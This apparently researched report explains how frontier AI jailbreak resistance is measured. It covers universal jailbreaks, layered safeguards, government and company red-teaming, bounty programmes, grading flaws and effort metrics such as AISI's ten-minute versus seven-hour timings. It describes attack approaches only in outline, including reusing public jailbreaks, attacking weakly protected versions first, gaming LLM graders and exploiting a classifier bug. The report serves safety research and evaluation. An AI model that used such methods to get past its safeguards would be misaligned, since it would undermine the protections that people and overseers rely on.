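# How much expert effort it takes to jailbreak successive frontier AI models

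## Universal jailbreaks, safeguards and the people who test them

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI system to provide help its safeguards are meant to block, from abusive text to usable instructions for growing a pathogen. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) reserve their strongest safeguards for the most dangerous uses, which in practice are biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Outside testers attack these safeguards with the companies' permission and record how long it takes to break them. The best-known timings come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that jailbreaking took ten minutes for one leading model and over seven hours for another released six months later. By the time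 the report was published, AISI had jailbroken every system it had tested.

The user carries out a jailbreak, whereas in an indirect prompt injection a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. Safety reports often discuss the two together, but a model can resist one well and the other badly.

### One bad answer and a method that keeps working

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at AISI, Xander Davies (2025) said that models look very easy to break on Twitter and perhaps very hard to break in some company papers. Part of the confusion arises because people use "jailbreak" for different things. A screenshot of a toxic reply, for example, is not evidence that the same person could get an accurate answer to a different forbidden question the next day.

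A universal jailbreak works across a range of prohibited requests without having to be redesigned for each one. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, describes it as a "reusable key" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Testers differ on how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal.

Testers look for universal jailbreaks because serious misuse would involve many interactions with the model. Davies ties the term to harmful processes of this kind. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reasons similarly. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September 2026 model, describes the main biological threat as a novice pursuing a known pathogen, who would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. A single answer that gets past one layer of defence therefore worries the company less. A novice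 whose jailbreak worked on only one question would still have to find others for the rest.

A jailbreak must also produce correct answers. Some attacks get a model to comply but make its answers unreliable, and a novice can't tell the good steps from the bad. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accounts for this in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that it published in July 2026. A jailbreak scores lower if only some of its outputs work and it takes an expert to tell which, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. AISI reports that its own universal jailbreaks draw out prohibited information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

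The many-steps argument is a hypothesis about attackers, as OpenAI acknowledges, and it fits laboratory work better than hacking. A single previously unknown flaw in widely used software could cause great damage, and Anthropic's draft scale lets graders raise a jailbreak's rating for one output of that kind, however narrow the technique behind it. OpenAI prioritizes broadly reusable attacks but also tracks narrow failures that would enable an important step in a severe attack. Governments may also act on narrow jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

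### The layers of a 2026 system

"Safeguards" are all the mechanisms meant to stop a user from getting prohibited help. In 2026, products usually layer several of them, and a universal jailbreak of a product has to get past every one that is switched on.

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which developers train the model itself to decline certain requests. Some also train it to reason about the relevant policy before it answers; OpenAI calls its version Deliberative Alignment. Developers also train models against attacks. OpenAI uses automated attackers, including one named GPT-Red, to try to trick its models, and trains new models to withstand the attacks they produce. Refusal training handles plain requests and many disguised ones that resemble those seen in training. Developers can also train a model to have more than one refusal boundary. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second,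 stricter boundary, which it turns on for accounts it considers risky and which rules out most of the ambiguous cyber work that ordinary users may do.

Classifiers are separate models that check a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and can block a response. They are meant to catch harmful text that a jailbroken model produces. OpenAI runs them in two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also checks the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until another check has confirmed this or ruled it out. OpenAI trains its biological refusals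 separately from its classifiers so that an attack which gets past one will not necessarily get past the other.

A classifier guards only against the kinds of misuse its makers built it to detect. AISI found that an extra monitoring model may cover a single category of misuse and leave the others much more open, which is one reason the same product can look well protected in a safety report and poorly protected in social media posts. When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale in July 2026, it wrote that classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and that users can jailbreak them too. To compensate, Anthropic uses a "safety margin", setting the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that only those that look very clearly safe get through. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. As a result, the classifiers block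 some legitimate security work, because finding a flaw to fix it looks a lot like finding it to exploit it.

The next layer is account enforcement. When an account triggers the monitors often enough, OpenAI may put it through deeper automated or manual review, then restrict it, move it to stricter settings or ban it. Enforcement can interrupt the long run of failed attempts most people would need to get a successful answer, though it cannot stop the first success itself. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports AISI's view that, late in their joint testing that year, developing a universal attack on the full system set off so many moderation flags that an ordinary user would probably have lost the account along the way. An attacker can open more accounts, and OpenAI lists work spread across sessions, accounts and products among the threats it plans for. It also concedes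 that account enforcement is a coarse tool that will catch some defenders.

Vetted access, the outermost layer, protects models indirectly. Giving professionals with a legitimate need wider permissions lets the developer restrict other users more tightly. OpenAI has one such programme for cybersecurity and another for biology. In both, it checks who applicants are, keeps monitoring on, and still refuses the most dangerous categories of help. In July 2026, Anthropic expected to keep blocking penetration testing and exploit writing on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knew were acting in good faith. Trusted accounts can be stolen, so individual members of OpenAI's cyber programme must turn on extra account security before they get the wider permissions.

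Most of these safeguards are lost with an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. Users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and choose not to run the classifiers. The developer has no account to ban and cannot recall the copies to fix a weakness. Figures for jailbreak effort therefore mostly cover closed models, which users reach through the developer's servers.

### Who does the testing, and who gets to publish it

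Developers' own teams have the best view of a system. OpenAI's internal red teamers (people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses) could read much that customers never see, including the internal policies behind the safeguards and GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI pays for this work and decides how much of it to publish.

AISI is publicly funded and describes itself, in *Our Research Agenda*, as the largest government team in the world devoted to AI safety and security research. By the end of 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 frontier systems, though not all of them for safeguards. It attacks safeguards to tell governments what the risks are and to help developers close the holes, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The second aim depends on the cooperation of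 developers, who give AISI access under voluntary agreements. This is often grey-box access, which shows testers more than a customer sees. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of safeguards and turned off account bans while it worked. Anthropic had AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine several successive versions of its classifiers. In December 2025 AISI added a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it added a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

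Only part of what AISI learns becomes public. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, written in December 2025, AISI said it had until then shared results mainly within government and with the companies. AISI does not name the models behind the ten-minute and seven-hour figures in the trends report, and it warns against reading the report as a comparison of particular models or developers. Readers can usually link an AISI result to a named product only through that product's system card, which the developer writes.

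The same goes for private red-teaming firms. OpenAI used four of them on GPT-6 Astra and gave them a testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. These firms have attacked several generations of OpenAI's models and know the policies and grading rules well, so they can do more in an hour than a newcomer can. The public sees their findings in OpenAI's summary. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic biological risks, also tested which biological requests the model's safeguards refused.

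Bounty programmes offer outsiders a prize for finding jailbreaks. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting them. Any disclosure programmes that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had did not cover jailbreaks. For biological, chemical and nuclear subjects, a researcher must be accepted into the OpenAI or Anthropic programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept an undisclosed grading rubric. Under Anthropic's terms, participants need its consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Its newer cyber programme for Fable 5 is unpaid, but anyone may submit without signing an agreement and may publish at a time that suits both sides.

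Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this, since both report jailbreaks to developers and have found the process frustrating. They accept that publishing a working attack early could do real harm. But their complaint about incentives holds whatever their motives. A company that advertises its model's resistance to red teaming also judges whether a submission counts as a break, so a bounty that ends with no winner depends partly on that judgement.

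Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers and also attacks released models on its own initiative. In July 2026 it launched its AI Security Leaderboard, for which it ran the same automated attacks on four frontier models and named all four. In this independent work, FAR.AI doesn't get the inside view that AISI and the private firms get, but it chooses which models to test and how to measure them, and publishes the ranking itself.

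### Why effort became the measure

AISI found that every system it tested up to the end of 2025 could be broken, so whether somebody can break a system has been a poor measure of whether safeguards are improving. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it suspected no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance, and that somebody would probably find universal jailbreaks in its new model eventually. OpenAI considers it likely that some exist for any model based on deep learning, and says it aims to make finding one take an attacker "considerable time and effort". Neither company offers a proof that perfect resistance is impossible. Their expectation rests on the record so far, and it also suits firms that want to release models now.

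When safeguards aim to make jailbreaks slower and more expensive, the useful measure is how much time or money a jailbreak takes. AISI counts expert hours, the time skilled red teamers work before they have a jailbreak that meets the test's standard. FAR.AI estimates the cost in dollars for an attacker using its own tools. A higher figure on either measure should mean that more attackers give up and those who persist leave more traces for monitors to detect. Davies, whose team produces the hour counts, calls them "a pretty rough metric" and said AISI was working on better ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions that the company is also working with others on a common rating system for jailbreaks.

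Anthropic's draft scale scores how hard a jailbreak technique is to obtain separately from how hard it is to turn into an attack once somebody has it. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted tester keeps confidential, scores zero for discoverability. If the same technique appears on a public forum, it gets the maximum score, even though the model hasn't changed. Expert hours measure only the effort of finding a jailbreak, which others can skip by copying a published method until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

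## Setting up a test: what counts as a break, what attackers are given and how effort is counted

A test of safeguards begins with a statement of what they are supposed to prevent. This is the first of five steps in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. A developer takes a rule from its usage policy, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, and turns it into a requirement that its safeguards stop users from carrying one out with the model. AISI recommends that the requirement also specify which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them. The developer then describes its safeguards, documents the evidence that they work, plans regular retests because new jailbreaks will appear after launch, and judges whether the evidence and the plan are enough. Third parties should gather some of the evidence, or at least review what the developer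 gathers. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers to work through.

The description of the safeguards should distinguish between protections inside the system, protections that keep attackers from reaching it, and the upkeep that both need. Red teamers who start with a working login test only the protections inside the system, so their hour count is not evidence of how well identity checks keep attackers out.

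None of the five steps sets a number of hours that safeguards must withstand. The advice to name the attackers still matters for any such number, because an effort figure is hard to use unless readers know whom the red teamers represent. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, uses a red team's estimate of the effort needed to evade safeguards to model the remaining risk. That estimate is too low if the red team had help that a real attacker would lack, and too high if the red team was less skilled than the attackers who matter.

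### When an attack counts as a success

AISI uses two standards for a successful attack in its trends report. In the comparison of the ten-minute and seven-hour models, an attack had to achieve a high rate of compliance with biological requests that the model was trained to refuse. AISI cautions that compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because it doesn't measure whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. When the report compares developers, categories of misuse and types of access, AISI measures the time experts take to find a "strong" universal jailbreak, which gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

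So the best-known pair of timings uses the easier standard. The difference may be small, since AISI says its universal jailbreaks generally come close to the baseline's accuracy. But the report doesn't give a percentage for "close" or the number of requests a jailbreak must cover.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the company's classifiers, which are trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They gave attackers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passes if it scores at least half as high as an answer to the same question from a model without safeguards. A jailbreak is a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produces passing answers to more than five of the eight questions. The strictest result they report is passing answers to all eight.

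Whether a jailbreak must pass on six questions or all eight can change the reported result. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the strongest system in the study. They found one attack that qualified as a high-risk vulnerability, with a discovery time of 30 hours, but no jailbreak that passed on all eight questions. The same campaign can therefore be reported as a break in 30 hours or as no break in more than 1,700. The second result is censored, meaning that the test ended without a break, so it shows only that the testers needed more time than they spent.

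The required level of detail matters just as much. Cunningham's team largely followed the protocol of an earlier Anthropic study, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which asked ten questions and marked the answers against two standards. When an answer needed half the detail of one from a model without safeguards, nine reports met the standard on more than six questions. When it had to match that detail in full, no report succeeded on more than five. Sharma and colleagues paid out as soon as answers reached half the detail, so participants had little reason to go further, and the researchers concede that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Cunningham and colleagues later raised the reward by 5% for each additional answer that reached three-quarters of the unsafeguarded detail.

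Some questions are also much harder to get answered than others. In the 2025 study, the hardest question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so a tester who dropped the hardest one would probably record a faster break. AISI has found some malicious requests that models answer without any jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues advise choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

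OpenAI first checks whether a jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra shows "coverage gain", meaning that it gets the model to do things OpenAI's policies forbid. If it does, testers measure how much ability the model loses while jailbroken. OpenAI does not mark jailbreaks against a fixed list of questions. For cyberattacks, testers use ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. A model scores higher for building a more powerful exploit from each flaw. Testers screen jailbreaks on a small part of the benchmark before running all of it. The loss of ability counts towards a severity rating, for which OpenAI publishes no pass mark.

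Measuring how much capability a model loses under attack helps testers avoid counting a jailbreak as a complete success just because the model complied. Cunningham and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and it got 74.2% right. Its score fell to 49% under one type of attack and to 32.3% under another.

Another advantage of ExploitBench is that software can check whether an exploit works. Its weakness is that Astra scores 100% on it even at the lowest reasoning effort, so a jailbreak might reduce the model's ability a fair amount and still leave it with a high score. OpenAI suspects that the 100% score partly reflects memorized old vulnerabilities.

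### How a language model marks the answers

A program can't check an answer about laboratory work by running it, and few experts could read thousands of attempts, so Sharma and colleagues used language models to grade the answers. They put each question to an unsafeguarded model five times. A language model extracted the key points of each answer, grouped them by topic, and merged the points that recurred into one rubric. A typical answer contained between 8 and 18 topics, and most unsafeguarded answers covered about two-thirds of the merged rubric. To grade a jailbroken answer, one model put it into plain English if necessary, and another counted how many of the rubric's topics it mentioned. If the rubric had 12 topics, an unsafeguarded answer would cover about eight, and a jailbroken answer would need four to pass.

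This method measures how closely an answer resembles what an unsafeguarded model would have written. If that model is wrong about a step, an answer that repeats the mistake can earn points. A correct answer that uses a different approach could earn few points.

The marking errors that Sharma and colleagues describe mostly favoured the attackers. Many of the highest-scoring reports had done well because their answers were very long, or because they answered a harmless rewording of the question that shared its vocabulary. Anthropic's researchers read a number of these reports and judged them much less useful than answers from a model without safeguards. They concluded that participants had attacked the marking, which was the weakest part of the set-up. The researchers had made the safeguards, so they had an interest in discounting high scores, but a second result supports their conclusion.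 When they sent a random sample of the attackers' prompts to a model without safeguards, only about 16% of the answers passed. Many prompts apparently kept too little of the original question for even that model to answer it.

For its automated tests, the same team added another model to judge whether the response really answered the question. This check reduced the number of harmless answers that the system marked as harmful. The bounty programme did not use it. A lenient grader accepts a break sooner than a strict one, so two tests with the same nominal threshold can record different times.

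Testers also have to decide whether a software bug counts as a break. One report in the 2025 programme at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to an implementation error that let through up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the output classifier had flagged the text. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a test of the whole product should record such a bug as a break, because a customer who found it would still have received the harmful text.

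### What the attackers can see

Most published tests give attackers easier conditions than they would have with an ordinary account. An attacker with an ordinary account sees a refusal, or an answer that stops halfway, and has to guess which safeguard was responsible. They also pay for failed attempts and may eventually lose the account because of them.

Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme worked through an API, the interface programmers use. Sharma and colleagues described the system's architecture to them, told them which of their answers had passed, and for most of the programme let them resubmit once. Sharma and colleagues consider this a conservative test because a real attacker isn't told which answers pass. Cunningham and colleagues gave participants more help by no longer charging for queries and by providing sample questions with their marking rubrics, which improved the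 quality of submissions. Seeing the rubrics presumably also made it easier to tailor answers to them.

Grey-box access let the private firms that tested GPT-6 Astra work on whichever stage had blocked them. OpenAI's own red teamers saw more, including the chain of thought and the internal policies, and OpenAI writes that this makes finding jailbreaks easier than working from the model's replies alone. It doesn't estimate how many hours either kind of access saves. An hours figure measured with such access is therefore lower than an equally skilled outsider's would be, but a reader can't work out by how much.

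Suspending account bans also makes the measured effort lower than an outsider's would be. OpenAI switched off bans for AISI in 2025, so the testers could fail as often as they liked. An outsider would have had to open new accounts or go slowly enough to avoid notice, and an hour count from such a test includes neither the extra work nor the delay. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI describes account enforcement separately from the red teaming and does not say whether it suspended bans for the private firms.

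Testers can also switch off whole layers of protection. OpenAI ran one set of jailbreak tests on Astra's refusal training alone, without the classifiers that customers face, and another on the model with its safeguards. Both appear in the same system card under the heading of jailbreaks. Breaking refusal training alone should take less time, and it doesn't show whether the classifiers would have stopped the answer.

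Most of this help lowers the published hours, but those hours are still not a safe minimum for real attackers. Unlike a test team, which is fixed and has a deadline, real attackers can keep trying for months and share what they find.

### Who attacks, and with which old attacks

AISI used expert red teamers for both of its well-known timings and expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. Bounty programmes draw on a wider range of people. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants, nearly all through an application form. A language model scored the answers for effort, skill and ethics. Some participants were new to jailbreaking, and others hunted bugs full-time.

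A large number of testers doesn't make up for a lack of expertise. In Anthropic's bounty programme for one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues built, participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities but no jailbreak that passed on all eight questions. Expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

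Familiarity with a developer's systems also saves testers time. The firms that tested Astra had gained theirs over earlier OpenAI launches, and the hours counted for the new test don't include that time.

The same is true of published attacks. AISI's expert broke one model in ten minutes by finding and applying a publicly known vulnerability that still worked. For the model that took over seven hours, AISI had to develop a new universal jailbreak. Part of the fortyfold difference therefore comes from whether an old attack still worked, and the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. The ten-minute figure is a good measure of how exposed a developer's product is today, since any attacker can look up the same vulnerability, but it doesn't measure how hard the model would be to break once that vulnerability was patched.

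Unless testers state their rule on reusing known jailbreaks, a short time to a break could mean either weak safeguards or a large collection of existing attacks. Testing known attacks separately from searching for new ones avoids this confusion. OpenAI first replayed known jailbreaks against Astra, then tried systematic variations of established attacks, and also searched for new methods. The time taken to find a new attack means more if testers also report that the old ones failed.

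### Hours, queries, dollars and computing time

Expert hours, AISI's unit, come closest to the everyday idea of effort. They exclude time spent earlier on tools and old attacks, and an hour of the best attacker's time counts the same as an hour of a competent attacker's. Automation also makes them harder to interpret, because an attack found by a script running for eight hours overnight may have taken only ten minutes of the tester's time.

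Organisers of bounty programmes cannot watch participants work, so they estimate the total hours. Sharma and colleagues divided time into short intervals and counted a person as working throughout any interval in which they sent at least one query. They asked 69 participants how many hours they had worked, then chose the interval length that best matched the answers. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The headline claim of "over 3,000" hours comes from the lower end of that range. The researchers acknowledge that people may overstate their own hours, which would inflate the total. Cunningham and colleagues used five-minute intervals, a rule that counts a single query as five minutes of work and leaves out any interval in which a participant worked without sending a query.

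A crowd's total also doesn't show how long each person worked. Sharma's team classed 183 participants as active. If they did all the work, the 4,720 hours average out to about 26 each, and many of them probably spent part of that time on the same obvious ideas. Thousands of hours from a crowd are therefore much weaker evidence of resistance than thousands of hours from one team that builds on its own results.

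Because their campaigns differed in size, Cunningham and colleagues prefer to count high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. Their strongest system had one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, a rate of 0.005 per thousand. Queries are easy to count from logs, but this measure treats a message that someone spent a day writing the same as one of hundreds of small variations from a script. The 198,000 attempts were made over 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, which suggests that scripts sent a good share of them. The rate also depends on whose queries are counted. The researchers included only participants whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the programme for something other than red teaming.

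OpenAI counts attempts differently when it tests Astra without the outer safeguards. It gives an automated attacker a limited number of attempts and credits the model only if none of them produces unsafe help. The result shows how the model's resistance declines as the attacker makes more attempts, but not how much time or money each attempt takes.

A dollar figure may be the prize paid for a jailbreak or the cost of producing one. The top payment of $35,000 in Cunningham's programmes was a prize, so it shows what Anthropic would pay. FAR.AI's estimates are costs. Such estimates can leave out the wages of the people who built the attacker's tools, and they fall whenever the price of using the models falls, even if the safeguards stay the same.

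Figures for computing time have similar gaps. OpenAI puts one measured part of its automated red teaming of Astra at 200,000 GPU-hours, measured in A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. A single A100 would need almost 23 years to do that much computing. The figure covers only the computing that Astra used to respond, not the models that wrote the attacks or otherwise helped. It also can't be compared with AISI's seven hours to the first break, because it is the total for a search that had privileged access and continued after finding jailbreaks.

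### One break, three figures

Suppose five red teamers each spend eight hours attacking a chatbot's biology safeguards. After six hours without success, one of them starts adapting an old attack from the team's library. Two hours later, she has a jailbreak that succeeds on six of eight questions. The team spends $300 on queries, including those to a model that helped write the attacks.

| What the rules count | Reported effort | What the figure omits |
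|---|---|---|
| The successful tester's time on the attack that worked | 2 hours | Her six earlier hours, her colleagues' 32 hours and the bill |
| The whole team's working time up to the break | 40 hours | The bill |
| Payments for queries up to the break | $300 | All 40 hours of work |

Each figure is correct under its own rules. Including the team's labour at $100 an hour would raise the $300 to $4,300. None of the three figures includes the time spent building the library, and without the library the two hours might have been two weeks. If the rules had required a pass on all eight questions, the team would have reported no break after 40 hours.

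## Expert tests on biological misuse, 2024 to 2025

AISI's earliest published attacks on safeguards took little effort. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024), AISI's name until February 2025, described research it had done for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Working with the company Faculty AI, it tried a range of ways to get round the safeguards of large language models. Basic prompting immediately got help with a dual-use task, meaning one with both legitimate and harmful purposes. More sophisticated jailbreaks took "just a couple of hours", and AISI judged that people with fairly little skill could manage them. Some harmful requests needed no jailbreak because they didn't trigger the safeguards.

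The drop from a couple of hours to the ten minutes AISI later reported for a newer model does not necessarily mean that safeguards got worse. The early testers spent those hours on elaborate methods although simple ones already worked, while AISI timed the newer model only until an expert had one good attack. AISI also warned that the summit demonstrations were not meant as robust evaluations, and it gave no pass mark for them.

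In April 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran more systematic tests on models the public was already using. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, published that May, identifies the models by colour instead of name. AISI tested the safeguards of four models with harmful questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and from a private set about dangerous capabilities that few people would need for a harmless purpose. It asked each model the questions plainly, then again using an attack it had developed for that model. It refined each attack on a small group of questions and measured it on different ones, so an attack that worked only on the questions used to build it would have scored badly.

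Without an attack, most of the models complied with few of the questions, though the model called Green complied with up to 28% of the private set. With an attack, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. AISI called the attacks basic and the models "highly vulnerable" to them.

AISI also checked whether the attacks made the models less accurate. It had no answer key it could report against for the harmful questions, so it asked harmless questions on similar subjects with and without the attack. The share of correct answers did not fall substantially, which suggests that the harmful answers were about as accurate as the models could make them. This evidence is indirect, because a model could in principle answer the harmless questions well and the harmful ones badly.

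The AI Security Institute (AISI) did not publish how long these attacks took. It planned to develop better ways to measure how plausible it was that users would find and use a given attack. It also planned to study other layers of protection, because the 2024 tests had mostly examined what developers had trained the models themselves to refuse.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's public evidence that jailbreaking has become harder comes mainly from one comparison in the December 2025 trends report. The comparison covers two leading systems released six months apart, at some point in 2024 and 2025. For each, AISI recorded how long an expert red teamer needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended categories.

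| | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Attack used | Publicly known | New and complex |
| Success rate | 98% | 89% |

AISI puts the difference in effort at about 40 times. It describes the two attacks as performing similarly, though the attack on the earlier system succeeded on 98% of requests and the attack on the later system on about 89%. Reaching 98% on the later system would presumably have taken longer, so in this respect the comparison slightly understates the difference.

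Both percentages measure compliance, not whether the answers were accurate or useful to a novice. AISI published a correctness check alongside its compliance rates in May 2024, but it reports none for these two figures. It expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours, though this is a judgement because it reports no test with novices.

AISI does not name the systems or say whether one company made both. It also does not report how many requests were made, how many people attacked each system, or whether the same person attacked both. It gives only one timing per system, so the ratio has little statistical weight. AISI notes that the versions it tests sometimes have different safeguards from the public product, but does not say whether these did. The seven-hour figure may therefore apply to a version that no customer used. AISI has good reason for some of this secrecy, since it withholds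 methods for high-risk tests to prevent misuse, and companies might not cooperate if it ranked them in public.

The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours "between model generations", a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The word "generations" goes further than the evidence, because it suggests a model and its successor, while AISI says only that one system came out six months after the other. AISI also found differences of ten times or more between recent models from different providers. If different companies made the two systems, some of the 40-fold difference could be a gap between those companies that already existed when the earlier system came out.

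Davies had shown the same timings in his talk, which FAR.AI posted about two weeks before the government's announcement. The trends report gives ten minutes as the time taken to "find and apply" a publicly known vulnerability, but Davies said his team was using a public attack it already knew about. By his account, the team spent little of the ten minutes searching, and someone who had never heard of the attack would have needed longer.

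Davies regarded the change as real progress, and said that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take his team seven hours to jailbreak. He attributed the gain to deliberate investment by companies rather than to models becoming more capable, and AISI likewise credits extra safety training, added monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. But he considered time a rough metric. He did not expect the problem to go away, and thought developers were "a long way from cracking it". Over two years, his team had answered each improvement in the defences with more sophisticated attacks, and he expected attacks to keep getting more complex, at least those from determined adversaries.

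If attackers also improve, the hours they need to break a system become harder to compare over time. A team with two years' practice should break a given system faster than it could have at the start, so a rise from minutes to hours would understate how much the safeguards had improved.

Davies and the trends report both state that AISI had broken every system it tested. In the report's summary, AISI says it found "vulnerabilities" in every system, which could mean partial weaknesses, but in the chapter on safeguards it says it found universal jailbreaks for all of them. This is strong evidence that a skilled and well-informed team could defeat the best safeguards of 2025, but weaker evidence about attackers in general, because AISI often worked with inside information. AISI also doesn't say how many systems it attacked, so readers can't tell whether it broke six or thirty.

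### Reporting, fixing and testing again

AISI's experts timed their attacks and also reported them to the developers, whose fixes are part of the reason later attacks took longer. The fullest public account is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). From May 2025, AISI attacked the biological safeguards for two products that OpenAI was preparing to release. ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer, came out in July, and GPT-5 came out in August.

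OpenAI gave AISI a version of its model with certain protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning that its monitoring models wrote while deciding whether to block a conversation. This reasoning let the testers see why an attempt had failed. AISI attacked a prototype and reported what it found, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI sometimes built a special configuration so that AISI could examine a weakness it had just reported.

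AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers on particular weaknesses, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies. A further group described flaws in how OpenAI had assembled the product, which let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Better classifiers would not have helped, because the content never reached them. AISI found these flaws because it tested the finished product as well as the separate safeguards. OpenAI also kept the universal jailbreaks that AISI had found against its monitors and used them to evaluate later versions.

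OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* system card, published in July 2025, reports that AISI's most serious findings were seven universal attacks, identified over four rounds of attack and repair using biological requests that OpenAI supplied. AISI ran the first rounds on o3, an older OpenAI model with an earlier set of safeguards, and the attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. This suggests that at least some of the weaknesses lay in safeguards or training that the two products shared.

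OpenAI patched all seven. *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, called this the first case its author knew of in which a government body had directly made a model safer. But OpenAI wrote in the system card that it would share the updated system with AISI for further testing, so no AISI results for the patched version were public when ChatGPT Agent launched. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that although OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities testers found, it was unclear how hard it was to find more.

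Two months later, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the full moderation system substantially stronger, which partly answers that objection. Universal attacks were still possible, but finding one took sophisticated techniques. Neither organisation has said how many hours those last attacks took, and the detailed public history of the two named products includes no timings. AISI's published timings are for two unnamed systems, and nothing that AISI or OpenAI has published shows that either was an OpenAI model.

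The many moderation flags that AISI set off would stop a real attacker only if OpenAI acted on them. OpenAI tested this on ChatGPT Agent by running two days of its red teamers' conversations through its enforcement process. The process queued every red teamer active on those days for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is a good result for bans as a defence, but OpenAI doesn't say how many messages the testers had sent by then or whether any had tried to avoid detection.

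Anthropic went through a similar cycle with AISI and CAISI over its Constitutional Classifiers, on models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave the testers versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so that they could develop an attack against a weakly protected version and then refine it against stronger ones. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores for their attempts and a record of known vulnerabilities. At critical stages the teams were in touch every day. The testers found weaknesses both before and after the models were released.

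Anthropic fixed several of these weaknesses one at a time. For one universal jailbreak, it decided that a patch would not be enough and restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. This should raise the effort needed for the next jailbreak more than a narrow patch would, because a narrow patch may leave similar attacks working. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. When Anthropic described the work in September 2025, it was still using that result to improve its safeguards. It did not report how many jailbreaks the testers found or how many hours any of them took.

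Anthropic mainly learned that single evaluations are useful, but testers who work on a system for longer find more complex vulnerabilities. Repeated testing also makes effort harder to measure. By its fourth round, a team knows the system better, and the system has changed in response to the team's reports. If the fourth break takes longer than the first, the safeguards have probably improved by more than the increase in time indicates. If it takes less time, the cause might be weaker safeguards or better-informed attackers.

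### Other experts on the same two products

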